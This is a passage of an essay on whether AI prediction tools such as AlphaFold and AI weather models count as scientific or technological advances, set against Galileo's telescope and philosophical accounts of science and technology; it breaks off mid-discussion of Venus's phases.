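# Are AI Tools for Science Scientific or Technological Advances? The Comparison with the Telescope and the Microscope

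## Prediction tools in science and the comparison with the telescope

A prediction tool is a machine-learning model that learns from examples with known answers and then predicts the answers for new cases. Over the past few years, such tools have outperformed older theories and simulations at several scientific tasks, including forecasting the weather and finding the shapes of proteins. They usually give no explanation that a scientist could apply to another problem. Some of their developers call them today's telescopes and microscopes, while critics regard them as very good engineering that does little to explain nature.

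### How a prediction tool is made

Weather forecasters now run the old and new kinds of model side by side. The old kind starts from known laws. The model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) takes an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and moves it forward in small time steps, computing the flows of heat, moisture and momentum at many points across the globe. If a storm deepens in the forecast, a meteorologist can look up which flows fed it, or rerun the model with a colder sea and see what changes.

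The centre's newer system, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, does not solve those equations. ECMWF's *Machine Learning* describes how engineers train such a model on about 20 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. They pair the state of the atmosphere at one moment with its state six hours later, and adjust the model until it turns the earlier state into the later one. The records implicitly contain the physics, but nothing forces the model to reproduce it. The new system still depends on the old one's estimate of current conditions, since both start from the same initial conditions, which ECMWF assembles from an earlier short-range forecast and around 60 million observations.

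The adjusting works in much the same way for most prediction tools, and Hansen and Succi (2026), in *A new kind of science*, set it out compactly. A model consists of layers, and each layer multiplies its input x by a table of numbers W (the weights), subtracts an offset b, and passes the result through a fixed function f, giving f(Wx − b). The last layer produces an output y. The training procedure compares y with the known right answer y_T and measures the error, L = ‖y − y_T‖. Then it moves every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error:

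W′ = W − α ∂L/∂W

Here α sets the size of each adjustment. The procedure repeats the adjustment over a huge set of examples until the error stops falling, and nobody writes down a rule about storms at any point.

A small error on the training examples proves little, because a model with enough weights can store them. Developers therefore test the finished model on cases they held back. The new weather models do very well on such tests. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, reports that models trained on past weather now beat the best physics-based forecasts on various headline scores, using a fraction of the computing power. But the review is about extremes, where a model that has learned only from the past has to extrapolate. Forecasting a heatwave hotter than any on record is close to a transfer test, which uses cases that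 differ from the training examples in a way that the right explanation would handle and a mere fit would not. The laws of motion still hold on a record-breaking day, but a pattern learned from milder days may not.

Physicists have an older reason for unease, which is the number of weights in these models. The physicists Hansen and Succi compare the models with Newton's law of gravitation, which has one constant to measure. Apples, billiard balls and the Moon all give the same value for it. Hansen and Succi propose a rough measure, f = D/P, the number of data points a model fits divided by the number of its adjustable parameters. Good theories have a large f, while machine learning often succeeds with f below 1, where a model ought to memorise its data and fail on new data.

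The measure is hard to apply precisely. AlphaFold, the best-known prediction tool in biology, has 93 million weights according to *How is AI impacting science?* (Nielsen, 2023), and it learned from about 170,000 protein structures. But each structure gives the positions of many atoms, so f depends on what counts as a data point. Hansen and Succi also concede that models with far too many weights often predict unseen data well, and that no systematic theory explains why. So f seems a better guide to whether a person could ever understand a model than to whether its predictions will hold.

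### AlphaFold in outline

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and what the protein does depends largely on that shape. Reading the amino acid sequence from a genome costs cents, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years per protein. *AlphaFold* (2020), DeepMind's announcement of its prediction system, cites two earlier observations about the problem. Christian Anfinsen proposed in 1972 that the sequence alone should determine the shape, so it should be possible to calculate the shape from the sequence. Cyrus Levinthal had estimated in 1969 that a typical protein has about 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, too many to try one by one in the lifetime of the universe, yet real proteins fold unaided, some within milliseconds.

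One line of research tried to simulate the physics. According to Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, this proved very hard even for proteins of moderate size because the computation is enormous, a protein's stability depends on its surroundings, and nobody has a sufficiently accurate model of the forces. AlphaFold grew mostly out of another line of research, which looked for clues in evolution, though its design also includes some physics and geometry.

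The software first searches large databases for sequences related to the one it is given, such as the same protein in other species, and lines them up in a table. Nielsen explains that this helps because the table shows which amino acids tend to change together across many relatives. If two such amino acids lie far apart along the chain, they probably touch in the folded protein and have evolved together to preserve its shape. If experimenters have already found the shape of a close relative, the software can use that too.

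The network then works on two tables, the aligned sequences and a grid with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein. Forty-eight blocks revise both tables in sequence, using each to update the other. The grid's updates run over triangles of amino acids because any three points in space obey the triangle inequality (no side can be longer than the other two together). This pushes the grid towards a physically possible shape. The last part of the network treats each amino acid as a free-floating body. All of them start at the same point, and the network shifts and turns them until they form a structure. It then feeds its results back in and repeats the process. A protein of 384 amino acids takes about a minute on one graphics processor.

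The network outputs the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen, plus a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. According to *pLDDT*, part of an online course from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), a score above 90 usually means that both the backbone and the side chains are right, and a score above 70 usually means that at least the backbone is. A score below 50 may mean that the region has no fixed shape in nature, or that the network had too little information to predict it. The score is itself a prediction, because the network learned during training to estimate how closely its answer would match an experimental structure.

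AlphaFold's first training examples came from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where experimenters have deposited their structures since the 1970s. Jumper and colleagues then had a first version of the network predict shapes for about 350,000 further sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained the same design again from scratch, drawing three in four examples from those predictions and the rest from the archive. They report that this second round improved accuracy considerably.

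The team tested AlphaFold on structures published after April 2018, when its training data ended. AlphaFold also entered CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have just found, or will soon find, but have not published. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold's typical backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry.

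DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have since run the network on most known protein sequences. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* give the current total as 241,070,489 predicted structures, more than a thousand times the number the network started from. Nielsen remarks of an earlier release that the predictions involved no additional experiments. Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*, count about 4.5 million users of the website. In March 2026 the database gained 1.7 million predictions of how two copies of the same protein fit together, according to EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*.

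### Kohli's comparison and the complaint against it

This collection of shapes brings the telescope to mind. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads scientific research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the 2021 AlphaFold paper, makes the comparison at length in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026), an essay for the journal *Daedalus*. Kohli begins with the telescope, which showed the vastness of the cosmos, and the microscope, which showed the fine structure of living things. The computer comes next, followed by artificial intelligence, "the latest instrument in this lineage". Kohli writes that AlphaFold "revealed what was always present but hidden from view", and describes GNoME, a DeepMind model that picked out 380,000 probably stable new materials for chemists to try to make, as a telescope scanning the sky. The essay ends by noting that the telescope did not make astronomers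 obsolete.

DeepMind had already likened AlphaFold to a telescope in the 2020 announcement. James Manyika, who edited the *Daedalus* issue, is also a senior executive at Google. In *Introductory Notes*, Manyika (2026) credits AlphaFold with learning the "grammar" of biology from data and so avoiding computationally demanding simulation from first principles, but acknowledges exaggeration and outright failures in the wider field. The comparison is worth checking because it comes so often from the makers of the tools, though that does not make it wrong.

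Kohli makes two claims. The first is that the tool gives access to facts that people could not otherwise reach. For protein shapes, the database supports this strongly, as far as its predictions are right. The second is that AI delivers "new levels of understanding". The essay offers much less support for this, and towards the end Kohli worries about it, noting that science has always aimed to understand as well as predict, and asking what happens when the tools find truths that people struggle to grasp.

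According to Hansen and Succi, the main objection to AlphaFold is that it is a tour de force of computer science and engineering but gave no real insight into folding, the motion that takes a protein chain from its unfolded state to its final shape. They hope to see machine learning combined with simulation grounded in physics. Nielsen makes the milder objection that a model with 93 million learned parameters is not a theory or an explanation in the usual sense, though people might one day get one out of it. In *AI's black box problem*, Malone asks on behalf of physicists whether science is entering an era of "discoveries without understanding", but ends by treating AI as one more tool.

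This dispute comes partly from two meanings of "the protein folding problem". Jumper and colleagues make claims only about the part that concerns a protein's final shape, while the critics want an explanation of how the protein folds. An admirer who cares about the shape and a critic who cares about the process can both be right about AlphaFold while agreeing on every fact about the system. But a disagreement remains even about shapes, because someone can know that a chain takes a certain shape without knowing why.

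### Three questions in one

The question of whether AI tools for science are the new telescope combines three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

Roughly, a scientific advance adds to what people know or understand about nature, and a technological advance adds to what they can do. One piece of work can be both. Prizes are a poor guide to whether a tool is a scientific or a technological advance, even the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which AlphaFold's two leaders shared.

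An instrument is a device or procedure that gives scientists access to facts their unaided senses or minds could not reach, so it can calculate as well as magnify. A telescope, however, collects light from the star it points at, while AlphaFold receives nothing from the protein in question except its sequence. Nielsen thinks this contrast is less sharp than it looks, because astronomers need a theory of optics to interpret what a telescope shows them. Old instruments also misled observers, who mistook effects of the instrument or the sample preparation for features of nature, and scientists had to learn how to catch these errors.

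**When does a prediction tool yield an explanation?** A phenomenon is a stable fact or regularity in nature that a theory may have to explain, such as the fact that a given chain always folds into the same shape. An explanation is an account of why the phenomenon occurs and what would happen if conditions were different. For example, the weather equations can be used to work out what would happen if the sea were colder. Understanding is a person's or a community's grasp of an explanation, which they show by using it on new cases. Opacity is an obstacle to getting an explanation from a prediction tool. A model is opaque when people cannot follow its route from input to output in terms that mean anything to them. AlphaFold is opaque even though its weights are public. Jumper and colleagues read off a provisional structure after each of the network's 48 blocks. They found that for some proteins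 the network reaches the final shape almost at once, while for a difficult coronavirus protein it rearranges the pieces through nearly its full depth. These provisional structures show how the prediction develops, but they don't explain why the protein has that shape.

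## What counts as a scientific advance and what as a technological one

### By aim

Most people distinguish science from technology by purpose. The best-known version of this idea comes from the philosopher Henryk Skolimowski, who wrote in 1966 that science concerns itself with what is and technology with what is to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, Herbert Simon made a similar distinction a few years later, saying that scientists ask how things are and engineers ask how they ought to be. By this standard, an astronomer who measures the distance to a star is doing science, and an optician who designs a lens is doing technology.

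Laboratory work doesn't separate neatly into science and technology. Radder (2019), in *Science, Technology, and the Science-Technology Relationship*, points out that experimenters routinely design and build apparatus, and write exact instructions so that others can repeat their results. If making things were the mark of technology, much of experimental physics would count as technology. Restricting science to the search for explanations would exclude taxonomists, who classify living things without explaining them. It would also take a side in a philosophical dispute, since Bas van Fraassen, for instance, holds that science aims at theories that fit what people observe, and treats explanation as an additional practical benefit.

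Radder thinks one part of the intuition is right, that technology aims to be useful to society at large, but even this needs qualifying. Researchers at the Philips electronics laboratories between 1947 and 1972 did not always have an application in mind, and scientists who apply for public money routinely have to argue that their work will be useful.

AlphaFold is also hard to classify by its aim, because the many people behind it may have had different aims. Hocquet, Wieber and Carrier (2025), in *And the winner is…Alphafold!*, see it largely as a promise aimed at the drug industry, and point to Isomorphic Labs, the spin-off that DeepMind funds to find new medicines. Jumper and colleagues presented it as an answer to a question that biologists had been asking for fifty years. Both descriptions may be accurate, but neither settles what the project achieved, since people sometimes set out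 to understand nature and produce only a tool, or discover a fact while trying to build one.

### By product

A more promising test is what kind of knowledge the work produces. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, divides useful knowledge into propositional and prescriptive knowledge. The Nobel Prize organisation's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a popular summary of the prize, defines propositional knowledge as a systematic description of regularities in nature that shows why something works, and prescriptive knowledge as instructions, drawings and recipes that tell people what to do. According to Mokyr, inventors before the Industrial Revolution mostly had recipes without knowing why they worked, and so had trouble improving them.

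The summary illustrates this with Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century Hungarian physician who noticed that far fewer mothers died when hospital staff washed their hands. He could not explain why, and the summary suggests that proof of dangerous bacteria might have convinced doctors sooner. But the example doesn't fit the two labels very well. Semmelweis had both a recipe (wash your hands) and a fact about the world (washing lowers the death rate). He lacked an explanation, and the summary's definition of propositional knowledge doesn't separate facts from explanations.

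Mokyr's earlier definition, in *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (1999), is broader. Mokyr uses S for everything a society knows about natural phenomena, whether people remember it or store it where they can retrieve it. S includes general laws, observations, measurements and catalogues, and even facts such as the properties of timber and the paths of ocean currents. A discovery is any addition to S. Techniques form a separate set, λ, of instructions "much like a piece of software or a cookbook recipe". Mokyr distinguishes the two with a test from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that an item in S can be right or wrong, whereas an action can only succeed or fail. Patent law makes the same distinction, since an inventor can patent a new technique but not a discovery.

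Much of the disagreement about AlphaFold reflects the difference between these two definitions. Under Mokyr's broad definition, a catalogue of protein shapes belongs in S as soon as people have reason to trust it, even if no one knows why the proteins take those shapes. The summary's narrow definition excludes the catalogue until someone explains why.

The boundary between S and λ is also slightly blurred. Mokyr notes that the statement "this technique exists and works" itself belongs to S, so anyone who gets a new technique to work learns at least one fact about nature, that the technique is possible. This fact is usually trivial, but it may not be for AlphaFold.

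### Technology as applied science

Some philosophers have tried to define technology by where it comes from. The classic statement is Mario Bunge's *Technology as Applied Science* (1966). Bunge held that researchers can use the methods and theories of science either to know more, which is pure science, or to increase welfare and power, which is applied science. Cytology, the study of cells, is pure, and cancer research is applied. Scientists look for true laws, and technologists use those laws to write rules for getting things done. Bunge counted anything people do without scientific theory or method, such as Roman engineering, as craft.

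On this account, a true law can justify a rule, but not the other way round, even if the rule works. Radder repeats Bunge's example of the telescope. Its designers rely heavily on geometrical optics, which treats light as travelling in straight lines. That theory is false, and wave optics is closer to the truth, but the telescope still works. It also depends on the lens grinder's skill, which no theory supplies. A working telescope is therefore poor evidence for the theory its designers used.

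Historians object to Bunge's account because much technology came before the relevant theory, including mechanical clocks, water power, metalworking and, most famously, the steam engine. Bunge's defenders can fairly reply that most of these cases date from the eighteenth century or earlier, and that modern technology relies on science much more. Bunge could also treat the account as a definition, under which a clock built without theory isn't technology, but this answers the objection only by narrowing what counts as technology.

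David Miller's objection applies to modern technology too. In *Putting Science to Work*, a lecture to engineers, Miller (2007) argues that theories run in the wrong direction for an inventor. A law of the form "whenever A happens, C follows" lets people predict C from A. But an inventor starts from a desired C and has to guess an A that a person could actually bring about, because the law does not supply one. Ernest Rutherford helped explain radioactivity in 1902 and proposed the atomic nucleus a decade later, yet in 1933 he still dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Miller also quotes a 1948 book on invention whose author asked whether anyone had ever found the right catalyst by using the many volumes of theory about catalysts.

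Miller probably overstates the case, because a good theory can greatly reduce the number of guesses, but the argument describes AlphaFold rather well. Its designers used science throughout, yet nobody derived the network's weights from a theory of folding. Training started from a desired result, a small error, and searched for weights that would give it, a process closer to very fast trial and error than to applying a theory.

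### Stokes and the two questions

Bunge's account puts pure science and practical work at opposite ends of a line, so that moving towards one means moving away from the other. The political scientist Donald Stokes rejected this picture in his 1997 book *Pasteur's Quadrant*. As Klahr (2019) explains in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, Stokes instead classified research by asking whether a quest for fundamental understanding inspired it and, separately, whether considerations of use did. Niels Bohr's work on the atom was inspired only by the quest for understanding, and Thomas Edison's work only by use. Both inspired Louis Pasteur, who founded much of microbiology while working on practical problems.

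Stokes gave no name to the remaining box, where both answers are no, but he placed there research that explores particular things systematically without seeking a general explanation or a practical use. His example was the work on birds' markings and numbers behind a well-known field guide to North American species. Klahr complains that readers have treated the scheme as a ranking with Pasteur on top, although Stokes intended no ranking and cared more about how research moves between boxes over the years.

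Stokes's scheme rebuts the argument that AlphaFold can't be science because drug companies want it. But it sorts research by what inspired it, so it has the same problem as sorting by aims. *Donald Stokes' Un-Named Quadrant*, an abstract for a physics meeting, focuses more on which came first, the learning or the use. It contrasts Pasteur, for whom an existing practice (winemaking) led to new learning (that life does not arise spontaneously), with Enrico Fermi, for whom existing learning (nuclear physics) led to a new use (the atom bomb). AlphaFold so far looks more like Fermi's case, since DeepMind turned the clue from evolution and the archive of solved structures, which biologists already had, into a tool.

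### Four things that can advance

All these tests ask for one verdict on a whole project. It seems better to list what a project can add and check each item separately:

- a device, meaning anything people have made and can use, including software;
- the know-how to build it, or another like it;
- facts about nature;
- explanations of those facts.

A scientific advance adds facts or explanations, and a technological advance adds devices or know-how.

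Devices and know-how need separate entries because people can have either without the other. When DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, Hocquet and colleagues recall, researchers could use it as a service for non-commercial work, but the company withheld the source code for months, so biologists had the device without the know-how. Scientists protested in an open letter. Some know-how is practical skill that people cannot fully write down. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, building on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something.

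The list sorts results, and a better detector and a new fact are different results even when a chemist gets both from the same afternoon's work. Some philosophers would still call the list naive. Chemistry World's *Appreciating technology's role in understanding how the world works* describes the view of Federica Russo, who argues that people and their instruments produce knowledge together and so prefers the single word "techno-science". Her view is hard to dispute as a description of how laboratories work, but it doesn't prevent us from classifying their results separately.

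The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which Kary Mullis devised in 1983, copies a chosen stretch of DNA. A technician heats the sample to separate the two DNA strands, then cools it so that short pieces of synthetic DNA, called primers, stick to either end of the chosen stretch. An enzyme then builds a matching strand along each original. Every round can double the number of copies, so thirty rounds can turn one molecule into about a billion (2³⁰).

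Biochemists already knew that heat separates DNA strands and that the enzyme polymerase copies them. Mullis's contribution, PCR, was know-how, and machines that automate the heating and cooling soon followed. People learned almost nothing new about DNA from the method except that it works, and it explained nothing they could not explain before. Thousands of researchers later used it to discover new facts. Mullis shared the 1993 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and few people seem to have minded that PCR did not improve the explanation of DNA.

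**Cryo-electron microscopy.** An electron microscope's beam damages biological molecules, and its vacuum dries them out. In the early 1980s Jacques Dubochet's group worked out how to cool a thin film of water so fast that it becomes a glass instead of forming ice crystals, which keeps the molecules in it close to their natural state. Joachim Frank developed ways for a computer to sort thousands of faint images of the same molecule by viewing angle and combine them into one three-dimensional shape. In 1990 Richard Henderson used electron microscopy to produce a protein structure in atomic detail.

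This work advanced both devices and know-how, and it also produced some facts. Physicists had only just learned that liquid water could turn to glass in this way. Later users, helped by better electron detectors, have determined thousands of structures. A structure shows where the parts of a molecule are, and biologists then have to work out what the parts do, so explanations came more slowly and from other people.

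AlphaFold's trained network is a device, and clearly an advance on what came before. The 2021 paper also advanced know-how by describing the method in enough detail for other groups to rebuild and retrain it. The AlphaFold database adds facts about particular proteins where its predictions are right.

AlphaFold's success also shows, more generally, that a protein's sequence, read alongside the sequences of its relatives, usually carries enough information for a computer to work out its shape, given a large stock of known shapes to learn from. People had hoped this was so, and building a system that worked confirmed it. This is an example of how, in Mokyr's account, technology can add to scientific knowledge. The finding is weaker than Anfinsen's proposal that the sequence alone determines the shape, since AlphaFold also relies on related sequences and earlier structures.

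Hocquet and colleagues say bluntly that AlphaFold does not explain the folding mechanism. Its users may well explain other phenomena with its help, such as how a bacterium resists an antibiotic, as PCR's users did. The question "is AlphaFold science or technology?" therefore gets four answers, and only the one about folding is a flat no. That answer is more disappointing than it was for PCR because many of the critics wanted an account of folding.

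### The Nobel prizes of 2024

This confusion between questions became public in October 2024, when the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded two Nobel Prizes on consecutive days for work on artificial intelligence. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton shared the physics prize, cited for "foundational discoveries and inventions" behind today's machine learning. Half the chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind for predicting protein structures, and the other half to David Baker for designing new proteins.

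According to the Nobel Prize organisation's *Alfred Nobel's will*, the physics prize is for "the most important discovery or invention", the chemistry prize is for "the most important chemical discovery or improvement", and only the prize for physiology or medicine is limited to discoveries. Inventions have won before, including PCR, so "it's only engineering" is not a valid objection to a prize in physics or chemistry. The will does require the discovery or invention honoured by the physics prize to be in the field of physics, and most of the anger was about that condition.

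Critics of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics said that machine learning is computer science. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder told Scientific American, in *AI Comes to the Nobels*, that the prize is a rare chance for the public to notice physics, and that this time it had gone elsewhere. The computer scientist Wendy Hall remarked that there is no Nobel prize for computer science and that this was "an interesting way of creating one". According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Who Developed the Building Blocks of Artificial Intelligence Win Nobel Prize*, Hall accepted that neural networks have had a profound effect on physics research but doubted that they are a result of it. *A Nobel prize in physics for something that is not physics* (2024), a blog post by a scientist at Case Western Reserve University, argues that a network's use of equations from physics does little to prove that the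 work is physics, because molecules consist of atoms and that does not turn chemistry into atomic physics.

In *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences bases its case on how the laureates got their ideas. It describes Hopfield's network from the 1980s, which stores images and recovers them from damaged copies. Hopfield borrowed the mathematics from the physics of magnetic materials, in which each atom behaves as a tiny magnet and the whole arrangement has an energy. Training sets the connections between nodes so that the stored images have low energy. Given a distorted image, the network changes its nodes step by step to lower the energy, until it reaches the stored image most like the distorted one. Hinton built on this with the Boltzmann machine, which uses statistical physics, the study of systems with many similar parts, to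 learn typical features from examples.

Durrani (2024), in *AI enters the fold with the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics*, adds that Hopfield is a condensed-matter physicist by training, and that physicists would have complained of neglect had the pair won the medicine prize, though the will's wording would have made that prize harder to justify. The science writer Anil Ananthaswamy agreed that both networks come out of physics, but told Scientific American that the link weakened with later developments, particularly the techniques that made feed-forward networks easier to train. Physics does seem to have a good claim on Hopfield's network and a much weaker one on the systems that made the prize topical. The committee chair's other argument, that physicists now use neural networks everywhere, shows only that they are useful to physics, which Hall had already granted.

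Hardly anyone doubted that the work honoured by the chemistry prize was chemistry, but people disputed how much of it was new and what the prize had recognised. David Jones, who worked with DeepMind on the first AlphaFold, told Scientific American that it involved no radical change in the underlying science. Other researchers were already using the evolutionary clue, some with neural networks, and Jones thought the achievement was how seamlessly DeepMind put the pieces together. Jumper similarly said that the team spent its time looking for ways to build what the field already understood about proteins into the design of the network. This sounds like a large advance in know-how, which fits Nobel's word "improvement".

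Hocquet and colleagues also object that the committee exaggerated in congratulating the winners for solving protein folding. The official wording in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024) is more careful, and describes the fifty-year-old problem as predicting structures from sequences. It is less careful with the word "discovery", which the committee's chair applied both to structure prediction and to Baker's construction of proteins that do not occur in nature. By Skolimowski's test, Baker's proteins are about as clear a case of technology as possible.

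*Don't Panic. AI Isn't Coming to End Scientific Exploration*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, defends the chemistry prize on grounds that Skolimowski might have accepted. It calls AlphaFold a superb tool, in line with other prizewinners such as the blue light-emitting diode (2014) and the lithium-ion battery (2019). This argument defends the prize well but gives little support to the claim that AlphaFold has explained something, since neither the diode nor the battery had to explain anything to win.

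### Chomsky's charge and Norvig's reply

The argument that good prediction is not science is older than AlphaFold, and its best-known version concerns language. At a 2011 symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary, the linguist Noam Chomsky criticised researchers who apply statistical models to language. He acknowledged that they had some successes, along with many failures, but thought their idea of success was new in the history of science because it "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data".

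In the transcript at Language Log, Chomsky uses the example of scientists who study how bees communicate. They run elaborate experiments, such as making bees fly to an island, to isolate what the bees are responding to. Someone could instead film many swarms, analyze the footage statistically, and perhaps predict the next swarm better than the scientists can. Chomsky argues that the scientists would not care, because they were not trying to predict swarms.

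Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, answered soon afterwards in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, which breaks the complaint into five charges: that engineering success is irrelevant to science; that modelling linguistic facts accurately is just butterfly collecting; that statistical models are incomprehensible and give no insight; that they simulate language in the wrong way; and that they provably cannot learn language. The first four are still debated, but the last is hard to defend now that statistical models hold conversations with more than a billion people.

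Norvig concedes that engineering success is neither the goal nor the measure of science. But he argues that science and engineering develop together, and that engineering success shows something is working right, so it is evidence, though not proof, of a scientifically successful model. He answers the charge of butterfly collecting by saying that science consists of both gathering facts and making theories, that neither gets far alone, and that Chomsky leans too far towards theory.

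Bunge's telescope shows that a device can work well on a false theory, so its success is weak evidence for the theory. It is stronger evidence about the facts. If AlphaFold consistently predicts the shapes of new proteins correctly, then some regularity connects sequences to shapes, and the network has captured at least part of it. But we can't learn from the success rate what that regularity is or why it holds.

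Chomsky's comparison with bees also fits proteins poorly. Bee scientists have little use for a forecast of the next swarm, but structural biologists badly wanted to know the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold didn't learn from unanalysed data either. Its first examples came from the Protein Data Bank, and Jumper has said that each entry there represents years of somebody's effort. Chomsky's criticism is therefore weak when applied to the predicted shapes. It still applies fully to the claim that AlphaFold has explained folding, because critics of that claim want an explanation, as the bee scientists do, rather than a better forecast.

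Chomsky and Norvig's dispute rests on a disagreement about nature. Chomsky expects a compact theory to underlie the messy data and thinks the job of science is to find it. Norvig sides with what he calls the algorithmic modelling culture, which holds that "nature's black box cannot necessarily be described by a simple model". If that is true of language or proteins, a critic who waits for a theory as short as Newton's law of gravitation may be waiting for an explanation that does not exist. A network's success rate cannot settle the question, because the network would score well on new cases whether or not a short theory existed.

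## What the telescope and the microscope contributed to science

When Kohli and DeepMind compare AlphaFold with the telescope, they rely on an account of what the telescope did for astronomy. Historians can check that account against the books, letters and nightly notes left by Galileo, his critics and the astronomers who repeated his observations. Astronomers accepted Galileo's main discoveries within a year, but biologists using the microscope needed more than a century and a half to agree on what living tissue looks like.

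### What Galileo saw

In 1609 Galileo Galilei, a mathematics professor at Padua, heard that a Dutchman had made a tube through which distant things looked near. His short book *The Sidereal Messenger* (1610) describes his first attempt to make one, a lead tube with a convex lens at the front and a concave one at the eye. The convex lens bends light from a distant point towards a focus. Before the light reaches that focus, the concave lens turns it into a parallel beam at a steeper angle. If the two lenses have focal lengths f₁ and f₂, things look f₁/f₂ times as large, so with the same eye lens, a weaker front lens gives greater magnification.

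Galileo's first telescope magnified three times. To do better, he needed a kind of lens that spectacle makers did not normally grind, so he taught himself to grind it. The historian Mario Biagioli estimates in *Replication or Monopoly* that Galileo reached 20 times in about four months and 30 times in under seven. Galileo thought a telescope had to magnify at least 20 times to show what he had seen, and he told readers how to test their own. They should fix two paper circles to a wall, one with 400 times the area of the other, and look at the small one through the telescope with one eye and at the large one with the other eye unaided. If the circles looked the same size, the telescope magnified 20 times.

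Galileo looked at the Moon first. The line between its bright and dark parts was jagged, and there were bright points in the dark part. Over two or three hours these points grew and joined the bright region. He concluded that they were mountain tops, which sunlight reaches before the valleys. When the Sun lit the Moon from the other side, the pattern of light and shadow reversed, as it would with mountains.

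Galileo took longer to understand what he saw near Jupiter. On 7 January 1610 he saw three small stars in a straight line near the planet, two to the east and one to the west. He assumed they were ordinary fixed stars. The next night all three were to the west, and he supposed that Jupiter had moved, though according to his tables it should have been moving the other way. After a cloudy night he saw only two, both to the east. On 11 January there were still two to the east, but they had moved further from the planet, and one now looked much larger. He concluded only then that the stars were circling Jupiter. He found a fourth two nights later, after mounting the telescope more firmly.

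Although Galileo was sure by 11 January and afraid that someone else would publish first, he kept recording until early March. The book lists more than sixty arrangements of the four moons over forty-four nights, which take up about 40 per cent of the text. Biagioli explains that he kept going because a few minutes at the telescope would have shown some bright dots, and early telescopes produced plenty of spurious ones. A flaw in a lens would hardly produce dots that stay on one line and swing regularly from one side of the planet to the other.

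### Bologna and Rome

On 24 and 25 April 1610 Galileo showed the telescope to more than twenty scholars at the house of Giovanni Magini, an astronomer in Bologna. Magini's assistant, Martin Horky, wrote to Johannes Kepler, the imperial mathematician in Prague, that the instrument worked wonderfully on Earth but was deceptive in the sky, where it showed some single stars as double. Magini told Kepler that nobody had seen Jupiter's moons distinctly. According to Museo Galileo's *Martin Horky*, both men held that the moons were an optical illusion, and Horky published a pamphlet against Galileo.

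But Biagioli points out that Horky's pamphlet records two tiny spots near Jupiter on the first night and all four on the second, in the same arrangements as Galileo's notebook. Horky had seen what Galileo saw but refused to believe that the spots were moons. His position was fairly reasonable, since he had only two nights of observations and the telescope doubled stars. Galileo left the next morning because he had to teach in Padua.

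Galileo did little to help others check his claims. He sent good telescopes to princes and cardinals, who would not compete with him, and none to Kepler, who had supported him in print and begged for one. His book gives neither the size of his lenses nor the way he ground them, an early case of people getting a device without the knowledge needed to make it. Biagioli argues that Galileo expected other astronomers to confirm his discoveries easily, and worried that they would then make the next ones before he did.

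Other people saw Jupiter's moons without Galileo there to show them. Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant with no particular background in astronomy or optics, built his own telescope and saw them in May. Kepler saw them at the end of August, through a telescope that Galileo had sent to the Elector of Cologne. Observers in England and France followed in the autumn. A few people refused to look. The best known is Cesare Cremonini, a good friend of Galileo's and, according to History Today's *Galileo's Telescopes*, the highest-paid academic in Italy.

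The most important confirmation of Jupiter's moons came from the Jesuit college in Rome, whose senior mathematician, Christoph Clavius, had helped to reform the calendar. According to Ledvoňová (2016), *„Nyní jsem hvězdným poslem já“* ("I am now the starry messenger"), the Jesuits were slow because their first telescope was not good enough and their order's rules discouraged members from backing novelties in public. A friend of Galileo's reported that Clavius had laughed at the four stars, saying that somebody would first have to build a telescope that put them there. By late November the Jesuits had two good instruments and could see the four objects, but Clavius still wrote that "we are not sure whether they are planets or not". The Jesuits kept recording the positions every night, and on 17 December Clavius told Galileo that the objects moved around Jupiter. The Vatican Observatory points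 out that one of Galileo's notes on the moons is his copy of these Jesuit observations, though at least one book has printed it as his own work.

In April 1611 Cardinal Roberto Bellarmino, who had looked through a telescope himself, asked the Jesuit mathematicians whether five reported discoveries were real or only apparent: the multitude of new stars, the triple shape of Saturn, the changing shape of Venus, the rough surface of the Moon and the four bodies around Jupiter. The mathematicians answered within days. They confirmed Venus's changing shape and Jupiter's moons without hesitation, but were more cautious about whether the whole Milky Way consisted of stars. They had seen Saturn as oblong, not as three separate bodies. They all accepted that the Moon looked uneven, but Clavius thought this came from denser and thinner parts of a smooth globe, while his younger colleagues accepted that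 the Moon had mountains.

### What the phases of Venus ruled out

Galileo made his most important argument about the planets after the book came out. In the autumn of 1610 he watched Venus change from a small round disc into a half-disc and then a crescent that grew larger. He wrote to Prague that the planet's diameter had become about five times as large. He also predicted that the crescent would thin until Venus passed the Sun, and that the planet would then reappear in the morning sky as a sickle and slowly fill out again.

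Venus has no light of its own, so the Sun lights the half that faces it. How much of the lit half we see depends on the angle α, measured at Venus, between the directions to the Sun and the Earth. The lit share of the visible disc is

k = (1 + cos α)/2

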